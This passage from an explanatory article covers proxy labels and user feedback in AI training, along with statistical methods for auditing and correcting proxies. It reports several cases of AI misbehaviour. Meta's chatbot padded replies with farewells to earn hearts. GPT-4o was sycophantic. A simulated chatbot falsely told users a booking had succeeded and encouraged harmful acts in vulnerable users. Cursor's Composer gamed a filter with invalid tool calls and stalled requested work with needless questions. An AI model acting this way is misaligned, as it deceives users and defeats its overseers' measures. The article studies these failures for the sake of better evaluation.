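Meta later trained a chatbot on the heart reactions that Han and colleagues had chosen as their proxy, and tested it on the public. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They added examples with hearts, which raised their share of the data from about 0.1% to 10%.

This enrichment gives the reward model more positive examples, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. Under the prevalence correction given earlier, a predicted 50% chance of a heart corresponds to a true chance of about 0.9%.

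The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this made little difference. They relied instead on a separate reward model for safety and used a third for helpfulness, both trained on data from expert annotators.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3 model. It wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the reply with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and only the weight on hearts varied. At least a million prompts from randomly assigned users went to each version:

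| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million messages, on a baseline of about 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Even in the aggressive version, more than 99.8% of messages received no heart, so the count doesn't directly measure whether most replies got better or worse.

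Han and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety. But the version with the 28% gain had the lowest helpfulness score, and both optimised versions broke safety rules slightly more often. The helpfulness score has no natural unit, but if the formula for comparing two replies holds here, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

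The chatbot became more cheerful, but its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In one conversation, it said goodbye each time the user typed gibberish. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

A chatbot optimised for hearts can raise its score by adding more farewells, without making the preceding conversations any more pleasant. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The farewell itself probably did little to earn the heart.

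### Why accurate predictions of hearts aren't enough

Before this experiment, Han and colleagues checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They compared the model's average score for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99, but this is still strong evidence that the model can predict hearts.

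The correlation between the reward model's scores and the hearts users give doesn't show that hearts measure quality. Because the scores are also based on hearts, the correlation could be perfect even if users gave every heart for charm. The researchers found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. A new version of the system that made more mistakes in a warmer tone could therefore score well and receive more hearts, which would appear to confirm that the score works.

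None of the ten earlier versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the correlation also couldn't show what such training would do. In the later experiment, the reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictions were still broadly right after optimisation, but helpfulness had fallen.

Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety. They warn that using the score alone would give too much weight to positive tone.

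### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

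OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

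A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes how this could happen. If people favour replies that mirror their views, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the chatbot agree more. OpenAI's account fits this explanation, but the company called it an early assessment and didn't publish a test with the thumbs signal removed. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

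The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI relied on to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

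The user trial was a weak check on the training because OpenAI's trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If agreeable replies get undeserved approval during training, they will get it in the trial too.

OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and to focus more on long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

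The Decoder summarises a New York Times investigation that reported a broader effort at OpenAI to increase ChatGPT use. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show how serious the stakes can be, but counting them can't establish how many the optimisation caused.

### Harm that earns a thumbs-up

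Experiments give clearer evidence that people can approve of replies that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to an AI that endorsed their side of a personal conflict or one that didn't. In one experiment, 804 participants read about an invented dispute, and in another, 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

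Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the endorsing AI more and were more eager to use it again. But they became more convinced that they were right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

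Random assignment means the endorsement caused these differences. It is less certain that the endorsement harmed people in the second experiment, because some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The invented disputes are stronger evidence of harm, since the researchers chose ones where most people had judged the user to be in the wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

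The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and later expressed regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. People can mark a reply down only for harm they notice, and they usually don't notice when they have just come to believe something false.

A rating covers a whole conversation, so these data can't show which reply pleased the user or how the same person would have rated a more cautious one. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. The reward model was less biased towards such replies than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either.

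Optimisation can also harm a minority while leaving most users unaffected. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and responded well. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted it to.

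This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot gave the others normal replies, and a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two with vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. However, the vulnerable users were easy to recognise because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users' vulnerability may be harder to detect, but a model trained on millions of conversations would have many more clues to learn from.

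### Whose reactions count

Users may give feedback far more often on some topics than on others. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for chatbots in use, with rates differing by a factor of 10 to 30 across groups of topics. If a topic made up a tenth of conversations and drew feedback 30 times as often as the rest, it would supply about 77% of the feedback, and a system optimised for that feedback would mostly be optimised for requests on that topic.

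Serious problems may be especially rare in feedback data. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study of feedback buttons, participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. But when they imagined a potentially harmful answer, some first looked for another way to report it. A company that trained only on thumbs-down ratings could therefore learn more about unhelpful answers than about harmful ones.

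Feedback in users' own words needs no button but has its own bias. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which examined about 6,300 conversations with a coding assistant, found that programmers were more likely to express negative feelings than positive ones. Liu and colleagues also found that praise was rare in chatbot logs. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When the researchers read some of these conversations, they found users praising models for complying with improper requests, sometimes to encourage further harmful answers. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would reward that compliance, much as Meta's reward model penalised proper refusals.

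### The case for learning from users

Despite these problems, user feedback has an advantage over paid annotation because it comes from people doing tasks they wanted done. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. A programmer who rejects an AI's edit knows things about the project that an outside annotator would have to guess. A complaint can also contain information that the model couldn't have worked out alone.

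Attempts to train on such feedback have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues first trained Vicuna, a small language model from 2023, to favour replies like those users had praised and avoid ones like those they had criticised. When they used one set of chat logs, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short exchanges, stayed at 6.09. On WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests, the score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

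The researchers then had a stronger model write new replies to the requests that had drawn complaints, and trained Vicuna on those replies. Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench when the stronger model had been shown each complaint than when it hadn't (6.68 versus 6.53), but lower on WildBench (24.5 versus 28.7). Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unstated wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

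A language model graded both tests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges overlook what feedback adds. They had two models revise replies that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, while the smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, another language model preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's.

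The results for real complaints are less reliable than they look. A complaint counted as "fixed" if a language model judged that the revision addressed it, which favours revisions written with knowledge of the complaint. The model's judgements also agreed poorly with human ones (0.24 out of a possible 1).

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a stronger test by inserting errors into replies. Agreement with human judgements was 0.81. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one, so it can help when it identifies a real error. But a model classed only 48% of the real complaints as relevant to everyone asking the same question. The rest were more personal, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and would be poor guides for training a model that serves everyone.

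### Learning from accepted code

Programmers' actions can provide a more useful signal than praise because the programmers have to live with the code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used them to train a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and 0 for suggesting nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

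0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. A comment writer trained only on commented changes never gets this option.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from leaving out unwanted suggestions. This helps programmers, because unwanted suggestions interrupt them, but the 28% would be a misleading measure of how much better the model had become at writing code.

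Cursor trains Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer can be simulated very realistically, but a user is much harder to simulate. Learning from real users avoids this problem, and Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Cursor gives no margins of error for these small gains, and an edit can also remain because nobody has noticed its faults.

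Training on live reactions also produced reward hacking. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never count against it. The filter would have done little harm in a fixed dataset, but here the model could exploit it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as failures.

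Composer also learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Giving zero reward for doing nothing had helped Tab avoid unwanted suggestions, but it encouraged Composer to put off work users had asked for. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

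## How can a mismatch be checked and corrected?

The most direct way to check a proxy is to draw a random sample from all the items, before any filtering, and have people label each item for the quality the proxy stands in for. A code review team could pick 400 changes at random from everything programmers submitted in a month, whether or not anyone commented on them, and ask experts which ones have a fault. The experts shouldn't see the original comments or the model's output, because either could influence their labels.

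Each sampled change then has a proxy, a prediction and an expert's label. Suppose 100 of the 400 changes received a comment and 120 are faulty. The model flags 100 changes, of which 75 received a comment and 60 are faulty.

| | Measured against comments | Measured against experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |

The team could have calculated the first column without an audit, but only the second shows that the model misses half the faults. The team can also compare the comments with the labels directly to see how many faults the reviewers missed.

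Running a tool silently on past work, as Google did with AutoCommenter, provides unfiltered inputs, but someone still has to label a sample of them.

### How many examples to label

If a share p of n randomly chosen examples has the property, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 30% of 400 changes faulty, the margin is 4.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%. Turning the formula round gives the sample size for a chosen margin m:

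n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

A margin of error of 3 points would require labeling about 900 changes. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, but the total number of changes hardly matters, so 400 labels are about as informative for a million changes as for 20,000.

Recall needs a larger sample because it depends only on the faulty changes. With 120 faulty changes, a recall of 50% has a margin of error of 9 points. If only 5% of changes were faulty, the same audit would find about 20, and the margin would grow to 22 points. A team can find more faults for the same effort by sampling flagged or commented changes at a higher rate, as long as it records the sampling rates and corrects for them afterwards.

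### Four levels of checks

Many teams have no random audit, only labels that some other process produced, such as a queue of suspicious cases for human review. Meta's proxymate is designed to check whether such labels are good enough to judge a proxy, and then whether the proxy is good enough to use. Darmon and colleagues divide its 46 checks into four levels:

| Level | Question | Example of a check | Remedy |
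|---|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the labelled examples resemble the population? | Standardised mean difference below 0.1 | Weight the examples |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the target on individual examples? | Average of (proxy − target) close to 0 | Subtract the average error |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the right overall figure? | Gap between the proxy and target estimates, divided by the target estimate | Prediction-powered inference |
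| Domain | Does the relationship hold across projects, periods or experiments? | I² below 25% | Adjust the estimate using past domains, or widen its margin |

The standardised mean difference is the gap between the sample's average and the population's for a feature such as project size, divided by the standard deviation. I² is the share of the variation between domains that sampling noise can't explain. Darmon and colleagues advise teams to tighten the default thresholds for high-stakes decisions.

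Representativity comes first because every later check uses the same labelled examples.

If a proxy's scores are too high but in the right order, a team can correct them by rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change the order, so a team whose proxy often ranks sound code as riskier than faulty code needs a better proxy.

In one of Meta's case studies, a financial risk team had to wait more than 60 days to learn how an experiment had affected nonpayment, so it built a model to predict the outcome immediately. The model's predictions were too noisy to pass a check on individual cases, but much of the noise averaged out, so the model was still useful for estimating an experiment's effect. In 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in actual effects, and the actual effect rose by an average of 0.98 for each increase of 1 in the predicted effect.

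The predicted and actual effects had the same sign in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Estimates of their size were less reliable: when the researchers predicted each comparison from the others, the average error was 0.84, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41. Meta therefore uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive, in about 300 experiments a year, and waits for the real outcome when it needs the exact size. Four disagreements in 27 is still a sizeable error rate for a yes-or-no decision, although some may come from noise in the real outcome. (Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but says that their relative sizes are preserved.)

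### Weighting an unrepresentative sample

Importance weighting corrects a sample that contains too much of one kind of example and too little of another. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = share of examples like x in the population / share of examples like x in the sample.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its AI reviewer's comments are useful. Large projects supply 80% of the labelled comments but only 40% of all comments:

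| | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Useful comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Small projects | 20% | 60% | 3 | 20% |

Weighting lowers the estimate from 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. The standardised mean difference for project size is about 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.1, so proxymate would have flagged the sample.

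The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a small group. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

For 1,000 labelled comments, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 500. The weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 500 comments drawn at random.

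Weighting works only if the labelled comments from small projects are typical of small projects, and likewise for large ones. This is the earlier condition that selection depends only on X, with project size as X. If people labelled only comments that had drawn a reply, the 20% for small projects could be wrong, and weighting would magnify the error. An error of 10 points in that figure shifts the unweighted estimate by 2 points and the weighted one by 6. Weighting also fails if the sample contains no small projects, because there are then no comments from them to weight.

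Weights are most reliable when the team chose the sampling rates itself. If an audit covers half of all commented changes and a tenth of the others, the team can calculate the correct weights from those rates. Otherwise, the team has to model how the examples were selected and may leave out a factor that affected the selection.

In Meta's second case study, weighting wasn't enough to correct the mismatch. A team wanted to estimate how common scams were among more than a million accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a review queue full of accounts already under suspicion. Scams made up 31.9% of this sample, and weighting lowered the estimate to 3.0%.

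The weights were so uneven that the check on effective sample size failed, so the 3.0% relied heavily on a few unusual accounts. Darmon and colleagues call it the best available estimate, not the truth. It still helped the team judge its three candidate proxies, one based on human review at larger scale and two on language models. Each agreed reasonably well with the experts on suspicious accounts, but after weighting they detected only 17% to 32% of scams. The team rejected all three and began work on a combination of several proxies.

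When weighting fails, Darmon and colleagues suggest collecting more labels where they are scarce, or limiting the conclusion to the part of the population that the sample covers well. A team can also report a range of estimates under different assumptions about the rest of the population.

### Correcting a proxy with a small audit

Prediction-powered inference combines a few expert labels with a classifier that can label everything. It uses a small audit to measure the classifier's average error and then removes that error from the classifier's estimate for the whole population. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

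estimate = proxy average for everything + (label average in the audit − proxy average in the audit).

Suppose a classifier labels 40% of all review comments as useful. In a random sample of those comments, it labels 38% as useful, while people label 33% as useful. The classifier's estimate is 5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all comments is 40% + (33% − 38%) = 35%.

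The estimate does not use the audit's own 33% because the classifier found a smaller share of useful comments in the audit than in the full set, which suggests that the audit sample was slightly worse by chance.

The margin of error for the corrected estimate is

1.96 × √(variance of (proxy − label) / n + variance of proxy / N),

where n is the number of audited comments and N is the number that only the classifier has labelled. If the audit covers 400 comments out of 100,000, and the classifier disagrees with people on 15% of them, the margin is 3.8 points. With the labels alone it would be 4.6 points, and the team would need about 600 labels to match the corrected estimate.

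The gain disappears if the classifier is poor. If it disagreed with people on 25% of comments, the margin would be 4.9 points, wider than without the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting the classifier's weight, down to zero if necessary. But *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) cites evidence that the improvement over using labels alone is often small in practice.

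*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the prediction-powered inference (PPI) formula for estimating an average is the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Software such as the library in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) now applies PPI to generative AI, where the proxy is typically a language model that grades another model's replies.

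According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the method works only if two conditions hold. The audit must be a random sample of the population or be weighted to resemble one, and the classifier must not have learned from the audit labels. If it has, it will look more accurate on the audited comments than it is elsewhere, and the margin of error will be too small. If the chance of getting a label depends on the label itself, every method tested in the paper is biased, including using the labels alone.

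The scam study shows how much the first requirement matters. With one proxy, the estimated share of scam accounts was 13.9%. Prediction-powered inference lowered this to 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted estimate of 3.0%. The method had measured the proxy's error on accounts from the review queue, which was a poor guide to its error on ordinary accounts.

Even a sound correction applies only to the average. If the classifier rates comments on newcomers' code 15 points too positively and is accurate about the rest, subtracting the overall error leaves both groups' figures wrong. To compare the groups, the team needs enough audit labels for each.

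### When not to correct

Correcting a proxy that is already accurate adds error, because the correction is itself an estimate from a small sample. Darmon and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference reduces the average squared error only if

|bias of the proxy| > σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between label and proxy. In the example of the comment classifier, σ is about 0.38. With 400 audited comments, the correction is worthwhile if the bias is above 1.9 points, and with 100 comments if it is above 3.8 points. The classifier's bias of 5 points is large enough in both cases. For a proxy with no bias at all, the correction adds σ²/n to the squared error and achieves nothing.

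This rule is hard to apply near the threshold, because the team's only estimate of the bias comes from the same audit. If the team estimates a bias of 2 points from 100 comments, the true bias could easily be zero or 8 points. An uncorrected estimate is also reported with a margin of error that leaves out this uncertainty. A team that needs the margin to include it may therefore prefer to correct anyway and accept a slightly larger expected error.

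### Adding the missing examples to the training data

Weighting and audits give a better estimate of how a model performs, but they don't change the model. If a model that writes review comments was trained only on commented changes, the simplest fix is to add uncommented changes to its training data, with "no comment" as the right answer. The model can then learn when reviewers stay silent.

Teams often discard many of these examples to save computing power, which distorts the prevalence. Twitter's engineers corrected for this when training models to predict the results of advertisements. *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (O'Brien, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how they discarded most of the advertisements that nobody clicked and gave the unclicked ones they kept proportionally more weight. A code review team that kept one in three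 uncommented changes would count each of those changes three times.

Some of the added examples are wrong, which is a harder problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 16% of uncommented changes were faulty, so a model trained on all of them would learn to miss the faults that reviewers miss. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, warn of the same effect in online shopping, where predicted purchase rates are consistently too low if the model treats every item a customer didn't click as one they wouldn't have bought. Experts can check a sample of the added changes, and the sound changes from a random audit are especially good examples of when not to comment.

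### Acting at random on a few cases

When a model decides which cases get a label, new labeled data can't reveal its errors in the cases it leaves out. Suppose an AI reviewer sends 200 of 1,000 changes to a human and approves the other 800. The company could also send the human a random 5% of the approved changes, or 40. If the human finds faults in two of them, each stands for 20 changes, so the estimate is 40 faulty changes among the 800.

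That estimate is very rough because, with two faults in 40 changes, the true number among the 800 could be anywhere from about 5 to 135. A smaller random share would interrupt people less but make the weights larger and the estimate even less stable. The university in the admissions example could likewise give every applicant some chance of admission, then weight each admitted student by one over that chance. But Rateike and colleagues point out that the resulting policy can change a lot between rounds of training, so an applicant's acceptance might depend on when they applied.

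Their alternative also learns from rejected applicants, whose applications show what applicants in general are like even though their grades are missing. In experiments, it produced more stable decisions than a method that used only admitted students.

Random decisions are much easier to justify in some settings than in others. An extra human review takes a few minutes of a programmer's time, but a judge can't release dangerous defendants to improve a dataset. O'Brien and colleagues note that showing advertisements at random is expensive, because each one replaces an advertisement that would probably have earned more.

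### Combining a few true labels with many proxy labels

A team might have 500 expert labels and hundreds of thousands of proxy labels. Training only on the expert labels gives an unbiased but imprecise model, while training only on the proxy labels gives a precise but biased one. Bastani (2018, *Predicting with Proxies*) reports that data scientists commonly average the two models, or train one model on all the labels and give the true labels more weight. Bastani proves that neither approach can reduce the error by more than a constant factor.

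Bastani's own method starts by training a model on the proxy labels. It then uses the true labels only to learn how the target differs from the proxy:

model of the target = model of the proxy + correction.

The second step penalises corrections that involve many features, so it changes the model only where the true labels give strong evidence of a difference. This needs far fewer true labels than learning the whole model from them, if the proxy and the target differ in only a few ways.

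Data from the travel site Expedia fit this assumption well. The site has many more clicks on hotels than bookings, and clicks and bookings depend on most features in similar ways. The main exception is price, since people look at expensive hotels that they won't book. A model trained on clicks would therefore recommend hotels that are too expensive, and a few bookings are enough to correct this.

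In code review, the correction might mostly need to account for a file's position in the list or whether the programmer is a newcomer. The method would help much less if reviewers' habits affect comments in dozens of small ways. The changes that experts label also need to come from the unfiltered stream, or the correction will be right only for the kind of changes that passed the filter.

### Modelling the filter and the outcome together

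Online shops have the same kind of filter as code review. A shop learns whether a customer wants to buy an item only if the customer clicks on it, but it has to rank all the items it could show. Ma and colleagues at Alibaba had records of 8.9 billion displayed items, of which customers clicked on 324 million and bought 1.8 million. Training a model only on clicked items would leave out more than 96% of the records.

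Their solution, the Entire Space Multi-Task Model (ESMM), uses the fact that every purchase follows a click:

P(click and purchase | x) = P(click | x) × P(purchase | click, x).

For every displayed item, the record shows whether the customer clicked and whether the customer clicked and bought. ESMM uses one neural network to estimate the probability of a click and another to estimate the probability of a purchase after a click. Training adjusts the first network to predict clicks, and adjusts both so that the product of their estimates predicts purchases among all displayed items, so the purchase network never trains on clicked items alone. The two networks also share the part that turns customers and items into numbers, which lets the purchase network benefit from the far more plentiful click data.

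On a public sample of the data, a model trained only on clicked items predicted purchases among those items with an AUROC of 0.660, and ESMM raised this to 0.686. For predicting a click followed by a purchase among all displayed items, the AUROC rose from 0.621 to 0.653. Ma and colleagues concluded that the method eliminates selection bias.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations*. They prove that ESMM's predicted purchase rates are too high on average if customers are more likely to buy the items they click than those they don't. ESMM counts every unclicked item as not "clicked and purchased", so the records still contain no evidence of whether the customer would have bought it after clicking. On test data from Alibaba, ESMM predicted an average purchase rate of 1.13%, but the actual rate among clicked items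 was 0.56%. The rate for all items, had customers clicked on them, was presumably even lower.

Wang and colleagues add a term that weights each clicked item by one divided by its estimated click probability, which lowered the average prediction to 0.60%. An item with a 4% click probability gets a weight of 25, and one with a 0.1% probability gets 1,000, so a few unlikely clicks can dominate training. A "doubly robust" version reduces this problem by also predicting the model's error on unclicked items. It is unbiased if either the click probabilities or the predicted errors are correct.

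In a six-day test on insurance recommendations in the payment app Alipay, the weighted version produced 2.8% more orders than ESMM and 10.9% more in premiums. But the daily difference in orders ranged from −9.8% to +9.1%, so the gain in orders could easily be chance.

It is also unclear how much of ESMM's advantage comes from handling the filter. O'Brien and colleagues compared six designs on Twitter's advertising data. ESMM did 1.2% better than separate models for clicks and conversions (such as installing an advertised app). A network that predicted the two separately but shared its early layers did 1.3% better than the separate models, even though its conversion part trained only on clicked advertisements. Learning from more data may therefore have mattered as much as removing selection bias. A single model that predicted conversions from all displayed advertisements, without using clicks,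 did 2% worse than the separate models.

No version of the correction can reveal much about items that customers almost never click. *On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) criticizes earlier corrections on this point, because clicked and unclicked items may have too little in common.

A comment writer could model both parts of its task in the same way, which would allow it to stay silent. The approach wouldn't work as well for finding faults, because a change can have a fault without receiving a comment. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), which still uses ESMM as a point of comparison, notes that ESMM's formula requires every conversion to follow a click. Similarly, a model that multiplied the chance of a comment by the chance of a fault among commented changes would count only the faults that reviewers commented on.

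### When nobody can supply true labels

When the target is impossible to observe or would take too long to label, a team can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the proxy would have to be to change the conclusion. In the general procedure that Fawkes and colleagues describe, the team states how the data could differ from the target, chooses a number that controls the size of the difference, and calculates the best and worst possible results for each value of that number. The number could be the share of proxy labels that are wrong or, for selection bias, the share of the population missing from the data.

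Suppose a team uses later bug fixes as its proxy for faults. Out of 1,000 changes, 20 needed a fix. The model flagged 100 changes, including 16 of those 20, so its measured recall is 80%. If up to 5% of the labels are wrong, that is up to 50 changes, more than the 20 recorded faults. The model's true recall could be 0% if the 16 fixes it caught were not for real faults, or 100% if the four it missed were not.

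Assumptions can narrow the range:

| Assumption about the bug-fix records | Possible recall |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 labels are wrong, in either direction | 0–100% |
| Every recorded fault is real, but up to 50 others are missing | 23–94% |
| Every recorded fault is real, but up to 10 others are missing | 53–87% |

The team can also work out how much error would change its conclusion. If it needs a recall of at least 50%, and every recorded fault is real, the conclusion holds as long as the records miss no more than 12 faults. Someone who knows the project can judge whether that is plausible much more easily than they can guess the true recall.

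Fawkes and colleagues found that small errors can matter just as much in real datasets. In one test, they trained a model on census data to have similar error rates for different groups of people. If 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing, the gap between the groups could be as large as the measure allows. The model may still be fair, but the data can't show that it is without further assumptions.

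The assumptions therefore need as much scrutiny as the data. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to show which ones the conclusion depends on.

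## What should be disclosed about a proxy, and what do rules require?

People outside the team that built a model can question its assumptions only if the team explains how it used its proxy. Suppose a company advertises a classifier that finds faulty code changes with a precision of 90%. To judge that claim, a customer would need to know:

- the target, the proxy and the reason for choosing it
- the event that let examples into the data
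- what the team left out, and how much
- prevalence in the data and in use
- the result of any audit against the target
- the uses for which nobody has tested the proxy

### A model disclosure

The table is a disclosure for an imaginary classifier trained, like CodeReviewer, on whether a change received a comment. All the values are invented, and the audit is the 400-change example from earlier.

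| Item | Statement (invented values) |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether a code change has a fault |
| Proxy label | Whether the change received a review comment from a person |
| Reason for the proxy | The company already records comments. Expert labels for 100,000 changes would have cost too much. |
| How changes entered the data | A colleague had to have reviewed the change. |
| Exclusions | Of 200,000 changes, 50,000 had comments. The team left out 10,000 that nobody had reviewed and a random 90,000 of the 140,000 that reviewers hadn't commented on. |
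| Prevalence of comments | 50% in the training and test data, 25% in use |
| Prevalence of faults | Unknown in the training data, about 30% in use (margin of error 4.5 points) |
| Test against comments | Precision 90%, recall 75% |
| Audit against faults | Experts labelled 400 random changes without seeing the comments. Precision was 60% (margin 10 points) and recall 50% (margin 9 points). |
| Untested uses | Other companies' code, code written by AI agents, approving changes without a human reviewer, rating programmers |

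The advertised 90% is the precision at predicting which changes receive comments when half of them do. In use, only a quarter of changes receive comments, which lowers the precision to 75%. The precision at finding faults, which is presumably what the customer cares about, is 60%.

The disclosure also lets customers adapt the figures to their own code. If only 10% of a customer's changes were faulty and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 28%.

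A team that hasn't done an audit can still fill in most of the table but should say plainly that nobody has compared the proxy with the target.

### Datasheets and model cards

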